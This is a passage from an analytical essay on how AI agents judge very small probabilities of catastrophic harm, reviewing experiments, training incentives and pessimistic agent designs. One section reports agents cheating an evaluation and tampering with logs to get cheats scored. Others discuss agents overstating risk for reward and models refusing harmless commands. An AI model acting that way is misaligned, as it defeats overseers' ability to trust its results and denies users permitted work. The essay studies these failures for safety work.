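A tester can raise the penalty, which lowers the break-even probability, until the agent stops acting. If the agent acts at a penalty of 1 million but not at 10 million, its choices imply a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

This works only if the agent considers a penalty ten times worse when it is ten times larger. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, note that choices depend on both the agent's attitude to risk and the value it places on each extra unit, and that their tests don't separate the two. They also found that some models did not seem to make trade-offs in certain scenarios. When a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, these models treated the limit as absolute. We can't infer a model's probability from such a refusal, because the model is following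 a rule.

Choices may not follow any simple formula, either. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted a wide range of utility functions to the lottery choices of six small open models. The best fit predicted 94% of one model's choices but only 60% of another's, where random guessing would have predicted 50%. A probability inferred from the second model's choices therefore means very little.

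### Described risks and experienced risks

People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its odds, but when they learn about it from feedback, they tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists call the second pattern underweighting of rare events, and Hertwig and colleagues documented it in 2004. The difference between the two situations became known as the *description–experience gap*.

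An AI agent might read in a manual that a command fails 1 time in 100,000, or it might have a record of 500 runs that all went well.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested the second situation in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. They had language models and 110 people choose 100 times between the same two options, without telling them the odds. One option always paid 0. In the first task, the other option was a gamble that paid 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, so it lost 0.1 per choice on average. After every choice, the player saw both options' payoffs. A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1, occasionally paid 10, and gained 0.1 on average.

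The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both small models from 2024. For each model, forty agents played each task as an ordinary chat, and another forty received a summary of all past rounds with every new prompt.

| Player | Took the gamble with a rare loss | Took the gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with summary | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini, chat only | 85% | 14% |
| GPT, with summary | 90% | 33% |
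| GPT, chat only | 82% | 49% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

Every group mostly chose the losing gamble, as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. A small distortion is enough to produce this, because the gamble breaks even if the rare outcome occurs 1 time in 11, and it actually occurs 1 time in 10. A player who always picked the option with the better average so far would take the gamble about half the time, because its past results often look favourable. People and models took it more often than that, which is the evidence that they underweight the rare outcome.

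Models and people reached similar totals in different ways. The models nearly always avoided the gamble straight after a loss of 10, but most took it again one round later. People were least sensitive to the loss three rounds afterward and then became gradually more wary, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns. In the first task, a rule of choosing whichever option did better last time matched 81–98% of the models' choices and 67% of people's.

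A model following that rule takes the losing gamble 90% of the time without using any probability. So although the models' choices imply a probability below 1 in 11, the models may never have estimated one. They also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to work out an average.

If the agent in the running example followed the same rule, it would run the command every time except right after a disaster. An agent that averaged perfectly would also keep running it until the first disaster, so a tester could not tell the two agents apart by their behavior before then.

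### Newer models and longer records

Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of this experiment on 2026 models. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which agents know the reward for going to a place but have 120 rounds to learn the risk of a predator there. But all its agents are copies of Llama-3.3-70B with assigned risk personas, so the results don't show how a model treats risk by default.

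The closest comparison is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices in two forms. One form stated the odds, and the other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each choice was a single decision, so the models got no feedback on what they chose.

The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly picked the option with the higher expected payoff in both forms. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose very differently in the two forms. Ge and colleagues compared versions of open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. However, several smaller open reasoning models also chose much less rationally when they had only a list of payoffs, so this training does not guarantee rational choices.

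Ge and colleagues also fitted a weighting parameter, $\gamma$, to the choices. A value of 1 means no distortion, a lower value means rare outcomes get too much weight, and a higher value means they get too little.

| Player | $\gamma$ with stated odds | $\gamma$ with past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
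| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

On these figures, the three reasoning models gave rare outcomes slightly too much weight when they read the odds and about the right weight when they read a record. GPT-4.1 reversed the human pattern, but the fitted formula predicts its choices poorly. The estimates are generally sensitive to modelling choices. When Ge and colleagues used another version of the same theory, the human figure for stated odds fell from 0.79 to 0.13.

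### Conflicting evidence on low probabilities

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about stated odds in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They showed five models and 120 people ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin. The colour split ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. Players guessed the colour of that box and bet part of their points on the guess. According to the fitted parameters, all five models distorted the odds more than people did, treating likely outcomes as likelier than they were and unlikely ones as less likely.

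DeepSeek-R1 took part in both studies. It gave low probabilities too little weight in one and too much in the other.

The betting task itself may explain this result. People bet cautiously at 6:4 and much more at 9:1, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet about 90% of their points at every split. If a correct guess wins as much as a wrong one loses, a player who wants the highest expected score should bet the maximum whenever the odds are better than even. A model that understood the odds perfectly and didn't mind risk would therefore bet high every time, although a formula can also account for those bets by assuming that 6:4 looked like 9:1 to the models. Li and colleagues themselves found that these two models came close to the best possible strategy.

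The same five models also learned well from feedback, and all of them beat another group of 120 people in a card game with four decks. Two of the decks paid more at first but left players worse off in the long run because of penalties. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that models react mainly to the latest outcome. However, most of the five models were larger than Horowitz and Plonsky's, the game was different, and neither study ran both tests on the same model. There was still some sign that penalty frequency matters. The two good decks paid the same on average, but three models preferred the one with rarer penalties and two preferred the one with small, frequent penalties.

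### Higher stakes and stated danger

Mikaelson and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Most were nearly risk-neutral when the stakes were small. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question, while Claude Opus 5's were less stable.

The leading models became more cautious as the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. In place of the gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol went from accepting a guaranteed payment equal to the expected value to accepting one about 8% lower, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10% less than the expected value to accepting 24% less. A test with only small stakes would have missed some of this caution. Mikaelson and colleagues say that gambles with very low probabilities of extreme outcomes still need study.

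They suspect newer models are more consistent because these models calculate the expected value. If so, a test that supplies both the odds and the payoffs mostly tests arithmetic. It doesn't test whether a model can work out the odds, which the agent with the cleanup command has to do first.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how dangerous participants thought a situation was separately from how they acted. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind, assigned urgency levels to patients and invested a portfolio. They rated the danger in each case from 0 to 100, and the researchers worked out how cautiously each participant acted at a given rating. Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most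 cautious in the other two tasks.

Two models can therefore agree on the danger and act differently, and a tester who asked only for ratings would miss the difference. But players in the drone task rated the danger after the flight, when they could look back on how it had gone, so their ratings don't reliably measure what they believed while steering. Some ratings were also unstable; when Qwen3-Max rated the same drone conditions repeatedly, the standard deviation was about half the average rating. Even if the ratings were percentages, a rating of 1 would be 10,000 times the break-even probability in the running example.

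### Predicting their own success

An agent also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to make a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, whether they would solve it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

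In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and the researchers chose tasks that gave each model a 50% chance of success. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their predicted chances of success, but those predictions were too high, so many models accepted too often. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time. Its stated chance of success fell much less, so a tester who looked only at stated probabilities would have missed most of what it had learned. GPT-4.1 barely changed.

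Models did not reliably judge their chances of success better as they progressed through a task. In a third experiment, on software tasks with many steps, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success at tasks on a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the easier set of tasks, GLM-5.2 expected to fail about 14% of the time but failed about 27% of the time, so it underestimated its failure rate by roughly a factor of two. The agent in the running example can tolerate an error of a factor of ten, but nobody has shown that the error stays at a factor of two when failure is much rarer.

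Failing a task is also different from causing harm, since an agent can fail without damaging anything, or free up disk space as requested but delete a database in the process.

### What incident reports record

Real incidents don't have the artificial stakes of an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, including by tampering with logs.

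OpenAI also reported, in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible. Some tried increasingly risky strategies as they used more reasoning effort. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

None of these findings includes the probability an agent assigned to the harm. An agent that persists may think harm is unlikely, expect harm and carry on anyway, or not have thought about it. The agent that refused had evidently considered whether the activity was wrong, but "malicious" is not an estimate of how likely or how large the damage would be. Although we can learn a good deal from the incident about how far agents will go to complete a task, it provides very little evidence about whether they underweight rare events.

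Most incidents leave even less evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. METR has called for investigations that trace how an agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists chain-of-thought monitoring among its planned improvements. To learn how an agent treated a rare harm, investigators would need to record whether it mentioned the harm before acting, what probability and size it gave, and whether either changed its plan.

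### From 1 in 10 to 1 in a million

The main gap in the experiments is that most of their "rare" outcomes are not very rare. Horowitz and Plonsky's rare loss occurs 1 time in 10, as does the least likely colour in Li and colleagues' boxes, and Mikaelson and colleagues' main gambles have even odds. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a much rarer outcome, in a choice between a certain $5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000, along with a matching choice between losses. The two options in each choice have the same expected value, so a model that prefers the gamble for gains and the sure loss for losses is choosing as if it overweighted the rare outcome. But 1 in 1,000 is still a thousand times the break-even probability in the running example.

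A curve fitted to ordinary probabilities predicts poorly at probabilities this small. In a common version of the theory, a small probability $p$ gets a weight of about $p^\gamma$. With GPT-5.1's fitted $\gamma$ of 0.81, a probability of 1 in 10 counts as about 14%, a mild distortion, but 1 in 10 million counts as about 1 in 470,000. That weight is above break-even, so a model that followed the curve would refuse.

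The fit for GPT-5.1 also has a parameter of 0.87 for the value of money. If the value of an amount $x$ grows as $x^{0.87}$, a penalty of 1,000,000 counts as only about 166,000 times the benefit. The weighted expected penalty is then about 0.35, and the model should act after all. These two modest distortions hardly matter at a probability of 1 in 10, but either can reverse the choice at 1 in 10 million. No one has measured whether either distortion persists at probabilities that small.

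### A test at lower probabilities

A tester can measure these probabilities without waiting for rare events by having the agent choose between a risk it has to estimate and one with known odds. The first risk can come from the importance-sampling example, in which a few machines have a hidden link to the live database and the true probability of harm is 1 in 100,000. The agent gets an inventory of the machines and the results of tests on linked ones, but not the true probability. The test then has four steps.

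1. Ask the agent for the probability of losing the database.
2. In a new session, offer it two ways to earn the same benefit. It can run the command on a random machine, or draw one of $N$ tickets, one of which means that the database is lost.
3. Repeat the choice with $N$ going from 10 to a billion in powers of ten.
4. Find the point at which the agent switches from the command to the tickets.

An agent that weighs the evidence correctly switches at about 100,000 tickets. If it switches at about 10 million, it is treating the command as a hundred times safer than it is. Both options carry the same benefit and the same penalty, so the switching point doesn't depend on how the agent values them. Testing nine choices 50 times each takes 450 short sessions per hazard. If the agent refuses both options, the tester learns that it won't take the risk, but not how likely it thinks the harm is.

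The tester should test the agent with the instructions it will have in real work. Wang and colleagues found that a bold or cautious prompt could move the same model from one end of the scale of a standard risk questionnaire to the other.

To test learning from experience, the tester can replace the inventory with a searchable log of a million past runs, ten of which destroyed the database. The disasters appear early in one version of the log and among the latest entries in another. If the agent knows that the machines haven't changed, it should switch at the same number of tickets in both. An agent that reacts mainly to recent outcomes will switch at a higher number when the disasters are old. This would repeat Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment with a rare outcome 10,000 times less likely.

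All of these sessions draw the agent's attention to the danger. To find out whether the agent would notice it unprompted, the tester can plant a link on a disposable machine, assign an ordinary cleanup task without mentioning risk, and record whether the agent finds the link before it runs the command. Suppose 1 real task in 1,000 involves a link that would certainly destroy the database, and the agent overlooks 1 such link in 100. It will then destroy a database in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, however good its estimates are when someone asks for them. With 1,000 planted links, the tester would expect about ten oversights if the planted links are as hard to spot as real ones.

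## Weighing whether capable agents would correct the error

Nobody has yet tested how agents treat harms near 1 in a million, and new models appear every few months, so a designer deciding now whether to trust an agent with such a trade-off must reason from how agents learn and what they can do. One argument is that training leads agents to systematically overlook rare harms. The main reply is that an agent capable of causing a catastrophe would probably know about this kind of mistake and correct it.

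### Penalties that never occur in training

Suppose an agent learns by trial and error whether to run the cleanup command. It runs the command in 10,000 training episodes, earning 1 each time and losing 1,000,000 whenever it destroys the database. The true probability of destroying the database is 1 in 100,000, so most training runs contain no disaster.

| Disasters in 10,000 episodes | Share of training runs | Average reward per episode |
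|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | +1 |
| One | 9.0% | −99 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | −199 or worse |

The average reward over all possible training runs is −9, which is correct, but no single run comes close to that figure. About nine agents in ten learn only the benefit. The rest learn to avoid the command and overestimate the risk at least tenfold. A developer who trained several agents and kept the one with the best score would almost certainly keep one that had never incurred the penalty.

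Training can also remove precautions. Suppose the agent can look for hidden links before running the command, and each check reduces its reward by 0.01. In a training run without disasters, an agent that always looks earns 9,900 and one that never looks earns 10,000, so training favours the one that never looks. Yet if the check finds 99% of the dangerous links, it reduces the expected penalty by 9.9 each time.

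An agent may also learn the wrong size for the penalty. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that must stop when their budget runs out. Losses beyond the budget don't count for the agent, although its owner may still bear them. In one example, an assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give. A moderate answer has a 10% chance of losing 20, an extremely detailed one has a 5% chance of losing 100, and each earns 10 otherwise. The moderate answer has an expected value of 7 and the detailed one 4.5. With losses capped at 10, however, the expected values are 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the detailed answer.

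If the cleanup agent's losses were capped at 100, its break-even probability would be 1 in 100, and it would run the command even if it knew the true risk exactly. To an observer, the agent would seem to have underestimated the risk. The cap can also have the opposite effect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that an agent that expects a lot of future reward has a reason to avoid anything that might end its run.

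### Irreversible and unprecedented actions

Trial and error works for mistakes that an agent can repeat. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an early experiment in which a learner played a ball-catching game with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. At first it did much worse than a learner that the researchers' protocol kept from making dangerous moves, but the gap shrank because it could keep making the mistake until it learned to avoid high speeds.

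*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, whose false statement a user can still correct, with an agent that has already deleted a record or sent a payment. If an agent fails to check an assumption at step two of a task, later steps build on that assumption, and the agent may eventually be relying mostly on its own guesses.

More capable agents also do more things that nobody has done before. A log of a million runs of a standard cleanup command is weak evidence about a script that the agent wrote this morning. As an agent gets better at inventing plans, it may therefore have less relevant experience for judging each one, even as it gets better at using that experience.

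Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't safely ignore an untried action or try it, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

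### Unlisted hazards and shared errors

An agent that adds up only the hazards it has thought of gives all the others a probability of zero. Suppose it lists four ways to lose the database and correctly puts each at 1 in 40 million, for a total of 1 in 10 million. If it has overlooked a hidden link that adds 1 in 100,000, its total is about a hundred times too low. More data won't necessarily help, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the agent observes.

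Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same hazard, while agents built by different teams would err in different ways. If the different teams' agents had errors with a spread of one power of ten around the true risk, about 16% of them would put it below break-even and act. The other 84% would refuse, and someone might ask why. Copies would all act or all refuse, so they wouldn't produce the disagreement that could reveal the mistake, even though copying doesn't make any one agent more likely to be wrong.

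### Why a capable agent might get it right

An agent can learn about danger from other people's accidents, just as people learn not to touch power lines without being electrocuted. A language model has read about deleted databases, failed backups and crashed spacecraft before it runs its first command. The argument from training, however, is based on agents learning about danger only from their own rewards. If an agent finds a record of a million comparable runs with ten losses, it can estimate the risk to within about a third without causing a loss itself.

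The agent can also investigate. Unlike the Heaven or Hell problem, most real choices come with clues, such as an out-of-date backup, an unfamiliar link in a folder, or a test that goes wrong on a disposable copy. If a check reduces the payoff by 0.01 and finds 99% of the dangerous links, a clean result lowers the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million, which makes the agent's original estimate correct. Running the command is then worth +0.89 after subtracting the 0.01 for the check.

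Capability and good judgement about risk probably go together to some extent. To carry out a long project in an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to anticipate what might go wrong and notice when its model of the situation has stopped working. An agent unaware that its models could be wrong would fail at many ordinary tasks before it could cause a catastrophe. The standard corrections for flawed reasoning, and for the bias that comes from picking the plan that looks safest, are also public, and an agent may apply them more consistently than a tired human reviewer would. Even copying an agent has an advantage, because a near miss by one copy can warn all the others the same day.

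This reply is weak because an agent's estimate also determines how hard it looks for danger. If the agent is certain that the risk is 1 in 10 million, it expects a check to save at most 0.1. It would run a check that reduced its payoff by 0.01, but not one that reduced it by 0.2. Yet running the second check first would still leave a gain of about 0.7, whereas running the command unchecked loses 9 on average.

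However, the agent needs only a little doubt to avoid this. If it assigns a 10% chance to the risk being 1 in 100,000, it expects the check to save about 1.1, so it runs the check. An agent whose best guess is badly wrong can therefore still act well, as long as it takes seriously the possibility that it is wrong.

### Agents that overestimate harm

Some incentives push estimates up. In *Preference for uncertainty and impact overestimation bias in altruistic systems*, Luck (2025) considers a system that earns reward for the harm it believes it has prevented. The reward is the estimated probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its estimated size, so the system benefits from exaggerating either one. It also benefits from working on poorly understood dangers, which leave more room to exaggerate. Luck considers this second bias more serious because it changes what the system does.

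In the running example, a monitoring agent that blocks the command would earn 10 by stating the true probability and 1,000 by stating 1 in 1,000. The post is a short argument without an experiment. The incentive to overstate the probability disappears if someone else supplies the estimate. It reverses if the agent's reward is the benefit of acting minus its own estimate of the expected penalty, since that agent earns the most by estimating zero.

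Experience can also leave an agent too cautious. The agent that had one disaster in 10,000 training episodes now puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. If it never runs the command again, it will never collect the long record of safe runs that would correct this estimate. Agents that underestimate the risk keep running the command until a disaster corrects their estimate.

Developers may also train caution directly. Some of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested treated certain safety limits as absolute, which would make them refuse even when the odds were good. But a model that has learned to refuse in situations that look dangerous may miss a danger that looks ordinary. For example, it could refuse a harmless command because the command contains the word "delete", then destroy the database through a hidden link.

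### Training on rare disasters

A developer with a simulator doesn't have to wait for disasters to occur at their natural rate. *FIRE* (2022), an older method for moving computing services between servers, makes server failures more common in training and then gives each one a smaller weight. It is importance sampling applied to learning. For the cleanup command, the developer could simulate a disaster in half of 10,000 episodes. Each disaster then gets a weight of 1/50,000 and each ordinary episode a weight of about 2, so the average reward is

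$$\frac{5{,}000 \times (-999{,}999)/50{,}000 + 5{,}000 \times 2}{10{,}000} \approx -9.$$

The agent learns the correct value after a short training run. But the weights depend on the true probability of disaster, as they do in testing, so a developer who assumed 1 in 10 million would teach the agent a value of +0.9.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimated that probability by importance sampling, with algorithms that learn which sequences of events tend to make a system fail. They combined several search distributions because a system may fail in several unrelated ways. These methods cannot find a hazard that is missing from the simulator.

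*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses cases where extreme losses are too rare to learn from directly. Its method fits a curve to the losses above a high threshold, extends the curve to larger losses, and trains a neural network to reduce the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. This objective can make an agent much more cautious. If it covers the worst 5% of cases, the expected penalty counts 20 times as much, and the running example's agent would refuse the command even at its own estimate of 1 in 10 million. But an agent that has seen only clean episodes has no loss to multiply by 20. Fitting a curve does not help either, because the command's penalty is either 0 or 1,000,000. The method suits dangers whose smaller losses are milder versions of the catastrophe.

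When catastrophes are common in training, a developer can train agents to avoid them. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), agents defend a simulated computer network, and an episode counts as catastrophic if its average alert level indicates a coordinated attack on many machines. Among the agents trained without a limit on operating costs, the type with the best average return over its worst 10% of episodes still had a catastrophe in 3.5% of episodes. Adding the limit reduced the catastrophe rate to 0.000 but also lowered the average return over the worst 10% from −5,864 to −9,694, so one reasonable measure of tail risk improved while another worsened. The measured rate of 0.000 is encouraging for a danger that used to occur a few times in a hundred episodes, but it is too coarse to detect a risk of 1 in a million.

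*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that a tester can use the extrapolation method of Jones, Tong and colleagues to forecast its worst performance on many tasks from its performance on a few. This could give developers much better estimates of tail risk, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model better at estimating the risk of its own actions.

### Agents that assume the worst

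Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to handle dangers that nobody knows how to list. The agent assigns a probability to each model in a large set of models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least $\beta$, and it judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. With $\beta = 0.95$, the models it ignores have a total probability of at most 5%. It hands the decision to a mentor, either a human or a trusted program, if every plan is worthless in the worst case or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

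The proof that this works is short. For any event $E$ that has never happened, imagine a model that matches the true world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once $E$ happens. Until then, this model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so experience can't rule it out. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to include the model, causing $E$ is worth zero in the worst case. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

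$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the imagined model. If $w_E$ is 1 in 1,000, keeping the lifetime risk below 1 in a million requires $1-\beta$ to be below 1 in a billion.

The agent therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely the harm is. Its designer does need some idea of how small $w_E$ might be, because a danger the agent considers less plausible requires a higher $\beta$. The guarantee also requires that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall to zero, that a program could recognise the event within set limits on time and memory, and that the mentor doesn't cause the event first. The calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter make $\beta$ adjustable because always planning for the very worst case did more harm than good in a 2003 experiment they cite.

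A pessimistic agent won't explore much on its own. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) leaves exploration to a mentor, who doesn't have to be an expert.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines these ideas in a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more from a novel scheme than it could gain. If $L$ is 1,000,000, the agent tries something new for a gain of 1 only if it puts the chance of the imaginary disaster below about 1 in a million. The design works because the agent's prior doesn't let it become that confident about a situation unlike anything in its history. The trade is the same as in the running example, except that the penalty is invented and applies to everything unfamiliar.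 If the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own planning never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. An event is simple if a short program could recognise it, so the guarantee may not cover a catastrophe that takes a long description. The mentor has to know a safe action in each situation but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. The real environment must again be among the agent's models, and the ideal version of the agent can't be computed.

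The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them, but it does so less and less often. If the agent plans roughly 100 steps ahead, the schedule in the proof would have a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and still about a quarter of the time after a billion. Another schedule might require less supervision, but it would need its own proof.

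### Agents that ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over possible worlds. In its setting, an agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent learns only what the mentor would do and never learns the probability of catastrophe.

They first prove that this is hopeless in general. They divide the possible situations into many small groups, so that advice about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds only a slight chance of catastrophe, but over a long enough series catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor could have avoided it completely.

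The result changes if similar situations carry similar risks. The agent can then follow an ordinary learning algorithm, which limits how often it differs from the mentor. It can also ask for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has asked about before, which limits how much harm each difference can do. Over a long series of situations, its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help in a shrinking share of them. This also requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest avoiding an application if no such mentor exists.

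Plaut and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world without resets, and in 2025 they proved that it can, under similar assumptions. But progress could be very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows, ignoring constants, as the number of steps $T$ to the power 21/22, which allows more than half a million questions in a million steps. The bound on the added risk of catastrophe falls as $T^{-1/22}$, so cutting that bound by a factor of ten takes at least $10^{22}$ times as many steps. These are worst-case bounds, and they expect that starting with a set of examples would improve them considerably. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

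Knowing what counts as similar is a harder problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which probably indicate similar cancer risks. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, they argue, a good description of the situation should treat the two spots as far apart. Two machines may likewise differ only in one hidden link. An agent that compares their inventories will find them nearly identical and won't ask for help, unless it already knows that links matter. The proof assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

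These proofs counter the claim that an agent must cause catastrophes to learn to avoid them. But they don't show that today's agents will avoid catastrophes, because a language model doesn't come with an explicit prior over worlds or a reliable measure of similarity.

### What evidence would decide the dispute

Estimates of tiny probabilities may improve as agents become more capable. The lottery experiments of Ge and colleagues give this some support, since the leading reasoning models did better than conversational ones. But training provides plenty of feedback about events that happen 1 time in 10 and almost none about events that happen 1 time in a million. To find out whether accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones, testers could give successive generations of models the same kind of reference events, with known probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and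 measure the error in powers of ten. If the error shrinks from one generation to the next at 1 in 100 but not at 1 in a million, general capability is not a reason to trust an agent's estimates of tiny probabilities. Some of the events should involve hazards that the task description doesn't mention.

A second disagreement is whether an agent that knows of a bias will correct for it when it acts. A model might explain the optimizer's curse correctly and then take the lowest of 100 risk estimates at face value. But a model's actions can also adjust more than its statements suggest. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, one model changed its choices more than its stated confidence.

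A tester could use plans that all carry a true risk of 1 in 100,000 and give the agent a noisy estimate of each plan's risk, along with records showing how risky such plans usually are and how large the errors tend to be. An agent that corrects for selection should refuse whether it compares three plans or 100, while one that doesn't will act more often as the number of plans grows. If a one-line reminder about selection makes the second agent refuse, it knew about the correction but wasn't applying it.

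The two sides also differ over whether training rewards the correction. Developers want agents that don't destroy databases, and the network-defence results suggest they can get rid of disasters they see often. But when a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance, an agent that skips a quick check scores better in nine training runs out of ten. The pessimistic case is strongest here because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how much the agent understands.

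An experiment could still show that the problem is easy to fix. A developer would train one agent on ordinary episodes and another on episodes with extra disasters and correct weights, then test both on hazards new to both. If the second agent looked for the new hazards too, it would have learned a general habit of checking. If it looked only for hidden links, the developer would have to think of every hazard in advance. Developers could also publish how many of an agent's training episodes contained an irreversible harm, and whether the agent lost reward for time spent checking.

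## Choosing how to act on an unreliable estimate

An agent that has to decide before these experiments are run needs a rule for acting on an estimate of 1 in 10 million that may be a hundred times too low. The simplest rules replace the estimate with another number and then compare the expected penalty with the benefit as usual.

| Rule | Probability used | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
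| Take the estimate at face value | 1 in 10 million | +0.9 | Act |
| Multiply it by a safety factor of 100 | 1 in 100,000 | −9 | Refuse |
| Never go below a floor of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −9 | Refuse |
| Use the worst value in a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −9 | Refuse |
| Round anything below 1 in a million to zero | 0 | +1 | Act |

With these settings, all three cautious rules yield the true probability. Their results differ once the estimate, the penalty or the evidence changes.

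### Multiplying by a safety factor

An agent can apply a safety factor without a theory of how its estimate went wrong, and a reviewer can easily check that the agent applied it. A factor of 100 on the probability has the same effect as a penalty 100 times larger, because $100p \times L = p \times 100L$. Either way, the agent acts only if its own estimate is below 1 in 100 million. A designer who can't change how an agent estimates can therefore put the factor into the penalty. But if the agent also multiplies its estimates by 100, the two factors combine to 10,000, and the agent refuses any action it rates above 1 in 10 billion.

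When the estimates are accurate, an agent that multiplies them by 100 refuses every action whose risk lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, although all of those actions are worth taking. The right factor depends on how often the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose nine in ten are correct and the rest are 100 times too low. The true probability then averages 10.9 times the estimate, so acting on an estimate of 1 in 10 million is worth −0.09, and the agent should refuse by a narrow margin. If only one estimate in a hundred is that far off, the average is about twice the estimate, and acting is worth +0.8. A factor of 100 would match the average only if every estimate were 100 times too low. For an estimate of 1 in 10 million, acting breaks even when one estimate in eleven is bad, and a tester can use reference events to look for that error rate.

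A safety factor also helps least when the estimate is most overconfident. If a bug makes the agent's script return a probability of 1 in 10 billion, multiplying by 100 gives 1 in 100 million, and the agent still acts. If the script returns zero, multiplying by any factor still gives zero.

### Setting a floor under every estimate

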